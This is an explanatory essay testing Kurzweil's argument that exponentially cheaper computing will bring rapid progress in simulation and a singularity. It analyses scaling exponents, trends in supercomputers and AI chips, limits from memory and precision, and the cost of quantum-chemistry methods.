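# Does faster hardware bring rapid progress in simulating complex systems, and does it bring a singularity nearer?

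## The argument from faster computers to a singularity

The technological singularity is a hypothetical future period in which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and technology changes too fast for people to foresee. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, traces the idea to the mathematician John von Neumann, who remarked in the 1950s that accelerating progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. In 1965, the British statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could build a better machine, which could in turn build a better one. Good called this process an intelligence explosion. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, called the outcome a "singularity" in the 1980s and argued in a 1993 paper that it was coming soon.

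The best-known version of the argument with dates is Ray Kurzweil's, which, unlike Good's, depends on a forecast about hardware. Kurzweil is an American inventor who started working with computers in 1960 and has dozens of patents, according to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025). He argues that computing gets exponentially cheaper, and that biology, brain science and the engineering of matter are turning into kinds of computing, so they speed up with it. He expects that computers will soon reproduce what a brain does, and that machines this capable will redesign themselves faster than people can follow. He puts the singularity in 2045.

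### The law of accelerating returns

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal period of time, and the time it takes to double is its doubling time. Ten doublings multiply it by about a thousand, and twenty by about a million, with most of the increase coming in the last few. Kurzweil illustrates this with lily pads: when they cover just under 1 percent of a lake, seven more doublings are enough to cover all of it. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Expect exponential progress*, he applies the same arithmetic to the Human Genome Project. Halfway through, researchers had collected only 1 percent of the genome, but the amount of data was doubling every year, so the project was on schedule.

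Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, explains such curves by two feedback loops. People use the tools of one stage of technology to build the next, which makes progress exponential. Success also attracts money and effort, which makes the rate of growth increase; he calls this "double" exponential growth. Each method eventually exhausts its potential, and another replaces it. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, describes integrated circuits, which in his account are only the fifth such method in computing, after mechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. Kurzweil tracks price-performance, the number of calculations per second that a fixed sum of money buys, through all five. Using data from 49 machines, he found that it doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years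 between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001.

In *The Singularity Is Nearer*, published in 2024, Kurzweil reports that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005, after inflation. That is roughly 13.5 doublings in 18 years, or one every sixteen months, which is also the doubling time he states. Doubling every year, the rate he gave in 2001, would have given a factor of about 260,000. Growth was very large but slower than that rate, and by his own numbers the doubling time did not go on shrinking. The claim that hardware improves faster than exponentially therefore needs other evidence.

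Kurzweil also makes a much broader claim, that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade, so that the twenty-first century will contain about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. Crediting each decade with the rate it reaches at its end gives that number (ten years at double speed, ten at quadruple, and so on, which sums to 20,460), while smooth doubling gives about 14,800. A bigger problem than the arithmetic is that nobody has a unit for progress in general comparable to calculations per second per dollar, which two people can measure and agree on.

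In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) replied to the writer Kevin Kelly's criticism of his graphs. He wrote that one may extend an exponential trend only after checking that methods exist to continue it and that these methods will not saturate. He also conceded that his well-known chart of milestones from the origin of life to the computer, which has logarithmic scales on both axes, shows only past acceleration and cannot be extended into the future.

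### How other fields are supposed to inherit the growth

Kurzweil extends a law about computers to cells and brains by widening the term "information technology". In *A singularity q + a*, a set of questions and answers published with the book, Kurzweil (2005) holds that everything of importance, including biology, will eventually consist essentially of information technology. Kurzweil (2006) already counts our understanding of biology as information technology. In the newspaper piece he reasons that nanotechnology "is an information technology and therefore subject to" the law, and much of the argument depends on this inference.

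Kurzweil's evidence is mostly about reading biological information. Sequencing one letter of DNA cost ten dollars in 1990 and about a penny in 2005. Decoding HIV took 14 years, while decoding the SARS virus took 31 days. The resolution of brain scanners was doubling roughly every year. By 2024 he could add that the price of sequencing a human genome had fallen by about 99.997 percent. Cheaper sequencing makes it cheaper to describe a cell's parts, but none of these impressive trends measures how much computation it takes to simulate the cell's behaviour. A reviewer on the discussion forum LessWrong, in *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity Is Near*, suspected Kurzweil of picking favourable examples and leaving out technologies that did not follow his law. That charge is weak without named cases, but the gap between describing a system and simulating it remains even if all his trends are right.

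His 2005 schedule went directly from there to AI. Researchers already had models of about two dozen of the brain's several hundred regions, and supercomputers would have the necessary speed by about 2010. He put that speed at 10^16 calculations per second in 2005, but at about a trillion in a 2024 interview. Effective models of the whole brain would follow by the mid-2020s, and by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, meaning that judges who converse with it by text could not tell it from a person. The machine intelligence created in 2045 alone would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005.

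In 2024 Kurzweil kept both dates but changed the emphasis. In the earlier questions and answers, he placed the singularity at the point where self-improving machines advance beyond unaided human understanding. In the later book, he describes it as people merging with AI, by connecting their brains to artificial neurons in data centres and multiplying their intelligence millions of times. The 2005 book included this merger too, but as one of many aspects of the singularity. He also insists more plainly that the word is a metaphor, that growth rates stay finite, and that "singularity" refers to how little people can now understand of what lies beyond it. In a 2024 Science Friday radio interview, *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil*, he said that the price-performance chart lay behind most of his predictions.

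### Four links

The inference breaks into four claims, and a person can accept any of them while rejecting the next.

1. Computing hardware keeps growing exponentially.
2. More computing power gives proportionally better simulation of molecules, cells and brains.
3. Better simulation yields human-level AI, or at least very rapid science.
4. AI then improves itself quickly.

Kurzweil counts "calculations", but the usual unit today is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. "Computing power", or compute, can mean either the number of these operations a machine does per second or the total number one job uses. The distinction matters because a slow machine can finish a large job if it runs long enough.

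Simulating a system means computing what it does from the rules that govern its parts. For example, a program can start with the positions of some atoms, work out the forces between them, move each atom a tiny distance, and repeat. A program that predicts from data instead finds regularities in many known cases and applies them to a new one, without having to follow the process in between. Kurzweil treated prediction as simulation in the radio interview when he cited AlphaFold 2 as "simulated biology". AlphaFold 2 is a neural network that Google DeepMind trained on protein shapes that experimenters had measured. It predicts a protein's folded shape without computing the folding from physics. It therefore needs far less computation than a simulation would, but it depends on decades of laboratory measurements.

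### What "proportionally better" would require

The claim about simulation is the easiest to test with pencil and paper, because it depends on how the amount of computation needed grows with the size of the problem.

If every guest at a dinner shakes hands with every other, ten guests make 45 handshakes and twenty make 190, so doubling the guests roughly quadruples the handshakes. This is polynomial growth, in which the work rises as N^k, where N is the size of the problem and k is a fixed number called the scaling exponent (here about 2). If the host looks for the best guest list by comparing every combination of friends, ten friends give 1,023 possible lists, twenty give just over a million, and thirty give over a billion. This is exponential growth, because each extra friend doubles the work. Kurzweil himself uses the same count to explain why AI programs built from hand-written rules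 stalled, since 100 rules have more than 10^30 combinations that might go wrong.

A faster computer helps very differently in the two cases. When cost grows as N to the power k, a machine M times faster can handle a problem larger by a factor of the k-th root of M in the same running time. The feasible size therefore takes k times as long to double as the hardware's speed does. Kurzweil's hardware doubling time of sixteen months gives the following results.

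| Growth of cost with size N | Feasible size with 1,000 times the computing power | With 1,000,000 times | Time for the feasible size to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | 1,000 times larger | 1,000,000 times larger | 16 months |
| N² | 32 times larger | 1,000 times larger | 2 years 8 months |
| N³ | 10 times larger | 100 times larger | 4 years |
| N⁷ | 2.7 times larger | 7.2 times larger | 9 years 4 months |
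| 2^N | 10 units larger | 20 units larger | no fixed time: one unit is added every 16 months |

The largest problem we can simulate grows as fast as the hardware only if the computation required is proportional to the problem's size. If the computation grows as a higher power of the size, the feasible size still grows exponentially but more slowly, so a weaker form of Kurzweil's inheritance claim holds. If the computation grows exponentially with size, the claim fails, because exponential growth in hardware produces only linear growth in feasible size. The computation for real simulations usually grows polynomially, though for some chemistry methods it grows as the seventh power of the size, and for an exact treatment of electrons it grows exponentially.

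Besides larger simulations, scientists want finer accuracy and longer stretches of simulated time, which also require computing power. A better method, however, can move a problem from a bad row of the table to a good one without new hardware. Such algorithmic progress need not keep pace with chips, and Kurzweil's chart omits it, so the chart alone may overstate or understate future progress.

### From simulation to an intelligence explosion

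The most literal way to produce AI through simulation is whole-brain emulation, which means simulating a particular brain in enough detail to reproduce its behaviour. Kurzweil instead wants to learn the brain's methods region by region and then program machines with them. Simulation might also matter without producing a mind, by letting chemists and biologists try out on a computer what they now try in a laboratory.

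These developments could be important without ending in a singularity. Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. That change could happen over decades, with people able to follow every step. An intelligence explosion is the narrower claim that AI improves AI in a loop, with each generation speeding up the next. A fast takeoff is the even narrower claim that AI goes from roughly human-level to far superhuman within months or less.

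Kurzweil puts human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045, with a smooth curve in between, so his dates do not describe a fast takeoff. But at the far end of that curve he imagines scientists a million times more intelligent than today's and a million times faster, who would make a century of progress in an hour. A million hours is about 114 years, so the speed alone accounts for the century. The calculation therefore assumes that progress keeps pace with thinking and never waits for a cell culture to grow or a factory to be built. The argument about AI thus leads back to the argument about chemistry and cells, because it depends on whether simulation could remove that waiting.

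### Why a broken link need not break the conclusion

The argument does not depend solely on studying the brain. In his reply to Kelly, Kurzweil wrote that such study was not the only source of intelligent algorithms, and until recently had not been a major one. He offered the brain as something like an existence proof, a reason to think that the software was attainable by some route.

The development of AI supports Kurzweil on this point but partly undermines his original schedule. Neural networks, as he describes them in 2024, typically start with random connection strengths and adjust them on examples until the answers come out right. They solve problems "without understanding them", and building them did not require a complete model of the brain. Hardware still mattered a great deal. The idea of networks with many layers dates from the 1960s but became practical only in the 2010s, and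 Kurzweil calculates that computing per dollar rose about 2.8 billion times between 1969 and 2016. Faster computers therefore helped produce capable AI through training on data, while brain simulation lagged behind. Proof that simulating a brain takes too much computation would not rule out this route, and the success of language models is not evidence that anyone can simulate a cell.

Kurzweil defends every step of the argument. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves dispute the step from hardware to brains, because they think scientific understanding does not speed up with the chips. Ramez Naam, a technologist and science-fiction writer, doubts that self-improvement would be fast, since each better mind may be harder to design than the last. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, replies to arguments like Naam's by saying that a problem can be computationally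 intractable and still leave room for machines far more capable than people.

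## How fast the computing power available for simulation grows

Kurzweil measures hardware by how much computing power a dollar buys. The computing power available to a simulation also depends on how much money and electricity go into one machine, how well its processors work together, and whether they are good at the kind of arithmetic that simulations need. In recent years, computing power has grown fastest in machines built for AI, which are poorly suited to many simulations.

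### Where the growth comes from

The oldest source of growth is the shrinking transistor. Moore's law still roughly holds for transistors per processor. Nvidia's P100 of 2016 had 15.3 billion transistors and its B300 of 2025 has 208 billion, a doubling about every two years and five months. But the B300 joins two large pieces of silicon, so part of the increase came from using more silicon.

Until the mid-2000s, shrinking a transistor also made it faster without making the chip hotter. Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM explained why in 1974. A transistor's power consumption is proportional to CV²f, where C is its capacitance (the charge it moves for each volt), V is the voltage and f is the number of times it switches per second. If engineers halve the transistor's dimensions and voltage, C halves, V² falls to a quarter, and f can double. Power and area both fall to a quarter, so each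 square millimetre of chip gives off as much heat as before while doing eight times the work. This pattern, called Dennard scaling, ended because transistors leak too much current at very low voltages, so engineers could not keep lowering V. With V fixed, halving the dimensions and doubling f quadruples the heat per square millimetre.

Manufacturers therefore largely stopped raising clock speeds. The Next Platform's *The Calm Before The Exascale Storm* links the end of Dennard scaling to a slowdown in supercomputers that began in 2008. The two fastest supercomputers in the June ranking by TOP500 (2026) have central processors that run at 1.55 and 1.8 gigahertz. Some desktop computers already ran above 3 gigahertz in 2003.

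Since then, designers have gained speed mainly by running many processors at once (parallelism) and by specialising chips for particular tasks. LineShine, the Chinese machine at the top of the list, has 13.8 million processor cores. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, calculates that Nvidia's GB300 (the version of the B300 that comes with Nvidia's own central processor) has roughly 200 times the performance of the P100 at about 5.5 times the price. The GB300 has fewer than 14 times as many transistors, so each transistor contributes about 15 times as much, largely because designers devoted much of the chip to circuits that multiply matrices (rectangular tables of numbers) in short number formats. Epoch AI weights each operation by its number of bits, so the comparison partly allows for the shorter numbers.

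The other big source of growth is spending. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to early 2025, an estimated 10 to 20 percent of world capacity. Summit, the American government machine that led in 2019, had 27,648 AI chips, drew 13 megawatts and cost about $200 million. By March 2025 the leader was Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, which had 200,000 chips, drew about 300 megawatts and cost an estimated $7 billion.

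The speed of scientific supercomputers has grown more slowly. TOP500 ranks machines by how fast they solve a large system of equations with 64-bit numbers. The combined speed of all 500 machines was 2.43 exaflops (an exaflop is 10^18 FLOP per second) in November 2020, according to TOP500 (2020), and 19.57 exaflops in 2026, according to *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). The table compares these trends. Its figure for 1994 to 2023 comes from a 2024 analysis by Benhari and colleagues, which Pilz and colleagues cite.

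| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading AI supercomputers, 16-bit speed | 2.5 times | 9 months | 2019–2025 |
| Number of chips in them | 1.6 times | 18 months | 2019–2025 |
| Speed per chip in them | 1.6 times | 18 months | 2019–2025 |
| Their electric power | 2.0 times | 1 year | 2019–2025 |
| Their hardware cost | 1.9 times | 13 months | 2019–2025 |
| Their speed per watt | 1.34 times | 2.4 years | 2019–2025 |
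| AI chip performance per dollar | 1.49 times | 1.7 years | 2023–2025 |
| Fastest TOP500 machine, 64-bit speed | 1.45 times | 1.9 years | 1994–2023 |
| Fastest TOP500 machine, 64-bit speed | 1.31 times | 2.6 years | 2020–2026 |
| All 500 machines together, 64-bit speed | 1.42 times | 2 years | 2020–2026 |

Performance per dollar has grown somewhat more slowly than Kurzweil's doubling every sixteen months, and in jumps. Epoch AI found that it was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as a new generation of Nvidia chips came to dominate sales. If the computation a simulation needs rises as the cube of its size, the feasible size doubles every six years at the TOP500 total's two-year doubling time, compared with every four years at Kurzweil's rate.

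The TOP500 total rose by only 4.4 percent in the latest half-year. TOP500 (2026) counted just 27 new systems in November, the fewest ever. According to ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026), the list's organisers blame AI companies' purchases, which have made memory and other components hard to get, and do not think technical progress has slowed. Scientists now compete for these parts with much richer buyers. However, six months is a short period, and the list may omit large machines because owners submit them voluntarily. LineShine, for example, did not appear on it until it ranked first.

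### Why simulations run far below peak speed

A machine's peak speed is the number of operations per second it would do if all its arithmetic circuits were always busy. Simulations seldom come close, partly because chips calculate much faster than they fetch numbers from memory. For example, a program that adds two long lists of 64-bit numbers reads two eight-byte numbers and writes one for each addition, so it moves 24 bytes per operation. Nvidia's new Rubin chip can move 22 trillion bytes to or from memory and do 33 trillion 64-bit operations per second. Its memory limits this program to about 0.92 trillion operations per second, under 3 percent of the peak.

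A program can run no faster than the chip's peak speed or the memory bandwidth multiplied by the number of operations the program performs per byte, whichever is lower. In *FP64 Performance and the Limits of Ozaki Emulation on HPC Systems*, Świrydowicz, Malaya and colleagues (2026) profiled 47 workloads from eleven scientific applications and benchmarks on a recent AMD chip and found that memory bandwidth limited most of them.

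Large machines also have to move data between chips. In a weather simulation, each chip might handle one patch of the atmosphere, and it needs the values along the edges of neighbouring patches before it can calculate the next time step. Each step also depends on the one before, so the steps have to run in order. More processors allow a larger region or finer detail but do not by themselves allow a longer stretch of simulated time.

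The computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 how severely any work that cannot be divided limits a parallel machine. If a fraction s of a job must run on one processor and n processors share the rest, the job runs faster by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s)/n).

If a job needs 100 hours on one processor, and one of those hours cannot be divided among processors, then 100 processors finish it in 1.99 hours, a speed-up of about 50. With 1,000 processors the speed-up is 91, and with a million it is just under 100, because the indivisible hour still takes an hour. To get even half of the ideal speed-up from LineShine's cores, a program would have to limit the work that cannot be divided to about one part in 13.8 million.

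John Gustafson, then at Sandia National Laboratories, replied in 1988 that scientists rarely use a bigger machine to repeat the same job. They run a bigger job, in which the part that can be split among processors grows while the rest often stays about the same. This is why machines with millions of cores are useful. The argument applies to making a simulation larger or more detailed, but not to simulating a longer period.

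Two benchmarks show how large the combined effect can be. High Performance Linpack (HPL), the test behind the TOP500 ranking, solves a dense system of equations, in which any unknown may appear in any equation. HPL lets a chip do many operations on each number it fetches. As insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025) explains, High-Performance Conjugate Gradient (HPCG) measures how fast a machine solves sparse systems. Each equation in a sparse system contains only a few unknowns, as when each point of a grid affects only its neighbours. HPCG starts with a guess and improves it in rounds, doing little arithmetic on each number and combining sums from the whole machine in every round. The results below, in petaflops (thousandths of an exaflop), come from the main June list and from TOP500's *HPCG* (2026).

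| Machine | Theoretical peak | HPL | HPCG | HPCG as share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine (China) | 2,736 | 2,198 | 22.0 | 0.8% |
| El Capitan (US) | 2,821 | 1,809 | 17.4 | 0.6% |
| Frontier (US) | 2,056 | 1,353 | 14.1 | 0.7% |
| Aurora (US) | 1,980 | 1,012 | 5.6 | 0.3% |
| Fugaku (Japan) | 537 | 442 | 16.0 | 3.0% |

Fugaku led both rankings in November 2020. LineShine is five times faster on HPL but only 1.4 times faster on HPCG, and the HPCG gain comes to between 5 and 6 percent a year. LineShine also draws 42 megawatts to Fugaku's 30, so the HPCG score per megawatt has not improved, going by the power figures in the main list. This comparison covers only two machines, and Fugaku's designers gave it unusually good memory bandwidth. HPCG is also close to a worst case and HPL to a best case, and most real programs fall between them. Even so, HPL scores have clearly grown faster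 than the performance of many simulations.

### Short numbers and long ones

AI chips have improved most at arithmetic with short numbers. A 64-bit floating-point number (FP64) holds about 16 significant decimal digits and a 16-bit one about three, while the 4-bit format on the newest chips can represent only 15 different values. Short numbers need smaller circuits and less memory traffic, and neural networks still work well despite the rounding. Lux, a new machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, has a peak speed of 317 petaflops at 64 bits, 20,000 at 8 bits and 40,000 at 4 bits, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026). The speed quoted for the same computer can therefore differ by a factor of 126, depending on the number format.

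Many simulations cannot use the larger numbers in that list because they need more precise arithmetic. In the most common 16-bit format, 2,048 plus 1 gives 2,048, because the next value it can represent is 2,050. A simulation that adds tiny changes to large values millions of times would lose many of the changes. Chemists often need to calculate a small difference between two very large energies, and a rounding error in the seventh digit of each can be as big as that difference.

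Some programs can do most of their work with low-precision numbers and then correct the result. On a version of HPL that allows this, LineShine reaches 7.92 exaflops, 3.6 times its score on ordinary HPL. The correction works for only some problems, so a machine's capacity for 64-bit arithmetic still matters. Chip makers' support for 64-bit arithmetic now varies widely from one product to the next.

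| Chip | Native 64-bit speed (teraflops, or 10^12 FLOP per second) |
|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 | 40 |
| Nvidia B300 | about 1.3 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 33 |
| AMD MI355X | 78.6 |
| AMD MI455X | 5 |
| AMD MI430X (expected in 2027) | 288 |

Nvidia cut 64-bit speed by a factor of about 30 between the B200 and the B300, which share the same basic architecture, and restored most of it in Rubin. AMD has separate chips for AI (the MI455X) and science (the MI430X). Its figure of 288 teraflops for the MI430X is an engineering projection, and nobody outside the company has measured the chip's speed yet. The American supercomputer Discovery, which will use the MI430X, is due in 2028, according to The Vanguard USA's *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500* (2026).

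Memory limits most simulations, but weak 64-bit circuits can still slow them if the chip's arithmetic is slow enough relative to its memory. Świrydowicz and colleagues split their workloads into 131 pieces of code and projected that arithmetic would become the bottleneck for about 50 of them on Rubin and about 100 on the MI455X. *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (Matsuoka, 2026) considers a common grid calculation that does about half an operation per byte. The B300's memory could supply enough data to run it at 4 teraflops, but the chip's 64-bit circuits reach only 1.3.

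### Emulating 64-bit arithmetic

Satoshi Matsuoka, who directs the Japanese centre that runs Fugaku, thinks scientists can use such chips through emulation. A program builds one precise multiplication out of many imprecise ones, much as people do long multiplication digit by digit. The usual method, the Ozaki scheme, has two versions. The older one cuts each number into seven or eight short slices, multiplies the slices and adds up the results.

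The newer version uses remainders. To multiply 23 by 34, one can divide both by 9, 10 and 11 and keep only the remainders. These are 5, 3 and 1 for 23, and 7, 4 and 1 for 34. Multiplying them in pairs and taking remainders again gives 8, 2 and 1, and 782 is the only whole number below 990 with those three remainders. Matching 64-bit accuracy takes 15 or 16 divisors, so each 64-bit matrix multiplication is replaced by 15 or 16 8-bit ones. But the B200 does 8-bit multiplications over a hundred times faster than 64-bit ones, so the method could in theory still be seven times as fast.

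Part of this gain is real. In *EmuGEMM*, Lu, Maeder and colleagues (2026) kept intermediate results on the chip and multiplied matrices of complex numbers up to 5.5 times as fast as Nvidia's standard routine on a Blackwell chip, the same generation as the B200. Nvidia has since sharply reduced the 8-bit integer circuits on the B300, but *DGEMM with Ozaki Scheme I/II on FP4 Tensor Cores* (2026) shows that 4-bit circuits alone can reproduce the 8-bit results exactly. For Rubin, Nvidia advertises about 200 teraflops of emulated matrix multiplication, six times the chip's native speed.

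The dispute is about how much of scientific computing consists of large matrix multiplications. Matsuoka argues that most programs built around matrices reduce to 8-bit operations, with two exceptions. One is the three-dimensional Fourier transform, which would run five to seven times slower on the B300 than the chip's memory allows. The other, with present software, is multiplying a sparse matrix by a single vector. His argument rests on a model, and he has not yet published the measurements that would test it.

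Świrydowicz and colleagues estimate that emulation suits less than 10 percent of scientific computing. In their tests on the B200 and MI355X, 8-bit integer emulation beat native arithmetic only for matrices with at least 4,096 rows and columns, and the largest matrices needed up to three times the memory. Emulation also lost accuracy when numbers in the same matrix differed enormously in size, while native arithmetic handled them correctly. The researchers all work for AMD, which is about to sell a chip with strong native 64-bit arithmetic, so they are not neutral. But Matsuoka, who argues the opposite case, also finds emulation weak on sparse matrices, the kind of work HPCG tests.

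Emulation speeds up whole programs less than it speeds up matrix multiplication. Nvidia reports a speed-up of 1.5 times for Quantum ESPRESSO, a program that simulates materials. Such modest gains follow from Amdahl's formula. If matrix multiplication takes half of a program's time and emulation makes it five times faster, the whole program runs only 1.7 times faster. Nvidia's software can also switch to native arithmetic where emulation offers no benefit, but native arithmetic is slow on a B300.

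### What could stop the growth by 2030

Pilz and colleagues extended their trends to June 2030. The leading AI supercomputer would then have two million chips, cost $200 billion and draw 9 gigawatts, as much as nine nuclear reactors produce. They think chip makers can probably supply the chips and investors the money, given past growth in production and plans such as the $500 billion Stargate project. They are more worried about power, since no existing industrial site uses close to 9 gigawatts.

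The main bottlenecks in AI chip supply in 2025 were advanced packaging (joining processors and memory into one unit) and high-bandwidth memory, rather than the processors themselves, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* (2026). Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

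Epoch AI nevertheless expects the main trends to continue through 2030. Builders can finish a gigawatt-scale data centre in about two years, and the largest one known already has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Meta's Hyperion site should reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028. If computing power grew 2.5 times a year from the 200,000 chips of Colossus in March 2025, it would reach about 2.7 million by then, so the plans are ahead of the trend. Although they are still only plans, they make a sudden stop in growth before 2028 unlikely.

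Most of the growth comes from using more electricity, which is a difficulty in the longer term. If operators could no longer add power, the leading machines would get faster only as their energy efficiency improved, by a factor of 1.34 a year. After ten years they would be 19 times faster, whereas growth of 2.5 times a year would make them almost 10,000 times faster. Pilz and colleagues suggest that AI companies could work around a local power shortage by spreading a training run over several sites. Scientists could do the same with many small, independent simulations. A single large simulation would be harder to spread out, because its parts would have to wait for data from distant sites at every time step.

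## Chemistry: how cost rises with the size of a molecule and the accuracy wanted

Physicists have known the law behind nearly all of chemistry since 1926, when Erwin Schrödinger published his equation for electrons and other small particles. A full solution of the equation for a molecule would give its shape, its colour and the energy of every reaction it takes part in, but for most molecules no computer could store that solution.

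A program that follows ten billiard balls needs 30 numbers for their positions. Electrons have no definite positions, so the solution, the wavefunction, contains a number for every possible arrangement of all the electrons together. On a coarse grid with ten points along each side, or 1,000 points in all, the wavefunction of one electron takes 1,000 numbers. Two electrons take a million, since each position of one can go with any position of the other, and n electrons take 1,000^n. One sodium atom and one chlorine atom, the smallest unit of table salt, have 28 electrons and would take 10^84 numbers, about 10,000 times the number of atoms in the observable universe.

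Chemists shorten the list by replacing grid points with orbitals, ready-made patterns that each hold up to two electrons of opposite spin. Full configuration interaction (FCI), the exact method, considers every way of placing the electrons in the chosen orbitals and finds the mixture of these configurations with the lowest energy. Propane has 26 electrons, 13 of each spin. In a minimal set of 23 orbitals, the electrons of one spin have 1,144,066 possible placements, so the two spins together have 1,144,066², or 1.3 trillion. The propane calculation was the largest FCI calculation up to early 2024, according to Loos, Damour and colleagues (2024), in *Go Green*. A year later, *Numerically Exact Configuration Interaction at Quadrillion-Determinant Scale* (2025) reported one with over 10^15 configurations, which ran on 1,500 computer nodes for more than eight hours. It described a single magnesium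 atom, which has only 12 electrons, but used many more orbitals. The size N of a problem therefore grows with the size of the molecule and with how finely chemists want to describe each atom.

### What faster hardware adds

Suppose a calculation of size N costs c·N^k operations, and the computing power available after t years is P·2^(t/d), so that it doubles every d years. The largest feasible size is the one whose cost uses up all the available power:

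N = (P/c)^(1/k) · 2^(t/(k·d))

This is the earlier rule that the feasible size takes k times as long to double as the hardware. The formula also shows that a more efficient program, with a smaller c, can handle a larger molecule from the start, but its feasible size doubles no sooner. If the cost is c·b^N instead, the result is

N = log_b(P/c) + t/(d·log₂ b)

and each doubling of the hardware adds a fixed amount, which is one unit if b is 2 and half a unit if b is 4.

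The table applies these formulas to the main methods, assuming that hardware speed doubles every two years, as the combined speed of the TOP500 machines has done. The growth rates come from *Quantum Advantage in Computational Chemistry?* (Gundlach, Sharkey and colleagues, 2025). The errors, in kilocalories per mole (kcal/mol), are rules of thumb for reactions between ordinary organic molecules and can be much larger for metals.

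| Method | Growth of cost | Typical error (kcal/mol) | Feasible size with 1,000 times the power | Time for feasible size to double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hartree-Fock | N⁴ | tens | 5.6 times larger | 8 years |
| Density functional theory | N³ (some versions N⁴) | 2 to 10 | 10 times larger | 6 years |
| MP2 | N⁵ | 2 to 10 | 4 times larger | 10 years |
| CCSD(T) | N⁷ | about 1 | 2.7 times larger | 14 years |
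| FCI | 4^N | none, for the chosen orbitals | 5 more orbitals | no fixed time: one orbital every 4 years |

Chemists aim to calculate energies to within 1 kcal/mol, which they call chemical accuracy, because the speed of a reaction depends exponentially on its energy barrier. At room temperature, an error of 1 kcal/mol in the barrier changes the predicted speed by a factor of about five, and an error of 5 kcal/mol by a factor of more than 4,000.

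In the Hartree-Fock method, each electron moves in the average electric field of all the others. To find this field, a program calculates the repulsion between pairs of electron clouds. Each cloud is a product of two functions, so each repulsion involves four, and N functions give about N⁴ repulsions. Hartree-Fock ignores the way real electrons avoid one another from moment to moment, so it gives only about half of the energy that binds a nitrogen molecule together.

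Density functional theory (DFT) works with the density of electrons, which has one value at each point in space however many electrons there are. The slowest step is usually keeping about N orbitals distinct from one another. A program compares about N² pairs of orbitals, each described by about N numbers, so the computing time grows as N³. DFT is popular because it takes less computing time than Hartree-Fock and is usually more accurate. But nobody knows the exact formula for one part of the energy, the exchange-correlation functional, so chemists choose among many approximations, and a faster computer does not reduce the error in the one they choose.

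MP2 (second-order Møller-Plesset theory) and coupled cluster start from Hartree-Fock and add corrections for electrons that jump together from occupied to empty orbitals. MP2 corrects approximately for pairs. CCSD(T), a form of coupled cluster, treats pairs more thoroughly and adds an estimate for groups of three. There are about N⁶ ways to move three electrons from three occupied orbitals to three empty ones, and each needs a sum over roughly N terms, so the computing time grows as N⁷. Chemists call CCSD(T) the gold standard because it sometimes matches the accuracy of experiments. In one benchmark that Gundlach and colleagues list, a calculation with 315 functions took 17 hours on six older Nvidia graphics processors. A calculation ten times larger would take ten million times as long on the same machine, or about 19,000 years.

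### Band gaps and the cost of one more factor of N

Even a difference of one in the exponent matters a great deal. A band gap is a range of energies that electrons in a crystal cannot have, and it determines the colour of an LED and the light that a solar cell absorbs. The simplest form of DFT, the local density approximation (LDA), treats the electrons around each point as if they belonged to a uniform cloud, and its cost grows as N³. GW, a more accurate method for calculating band gaps, accounts for how other electrons rearrange themselves around each one, and the cost of conventional GW grows as N⁴.

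Suppose that an LDA calculation for a crystal with 100 outer electrons takes one minute on a 128-core machine, and that both methods have the same constant c.

| Outer electrons | LDA (N³) | GW (N⁴) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 1,000 | about 17 hours | about 2 years |
| 10,000 | about 2 years | about 19,000 years |

The extra computation makes calculated band gaps much more accurate, but errors remain. In 2006, Mark van Schilfgaarde, Takao Kotani and Sergey Faleev compared calculated band gaps with measured ones. LDA often gave less than half the measured value. Their most complete version of GW came much closer but was still off by about 7 percent for calcium oxide, 8 percent for diamond and 11 percent for zinc oxide. These errors come from the approximations in GW, so running the same calculation on a faster machine would not remove them. Getting every band gap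 to within 1 percent requires a better method.

### Lower exponents

The last column of the GW table overestimates future computing times, because the exponent depends on the method and chemists can change the method. *StochasticGW-GPU* (Thomas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) replaces long sums over orbitals with averages over random samples, so computing time grows nearly in proportion to the number of electrons. The paper reports band gaps for silicon clusters with up to 10,001 atoms and 35,144 electrons. Extending the table's N⁴ column to that size gives about three million years, but each energy level took only minutes on many graphics processors.

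Their quoted precision of 0.03 electronvolts covers only the random error from sampling, not the errors of GW itself. Cutting the random error tenfold takes a hundred times as many samples. For small crystals, better programs have also reduced the constant c. According to *Efficient GW band structure calculations using Gaussian basis functions* (2025), a laptop can now do a complete GW calculation for a semiconductor a few atoms thick in about a day.

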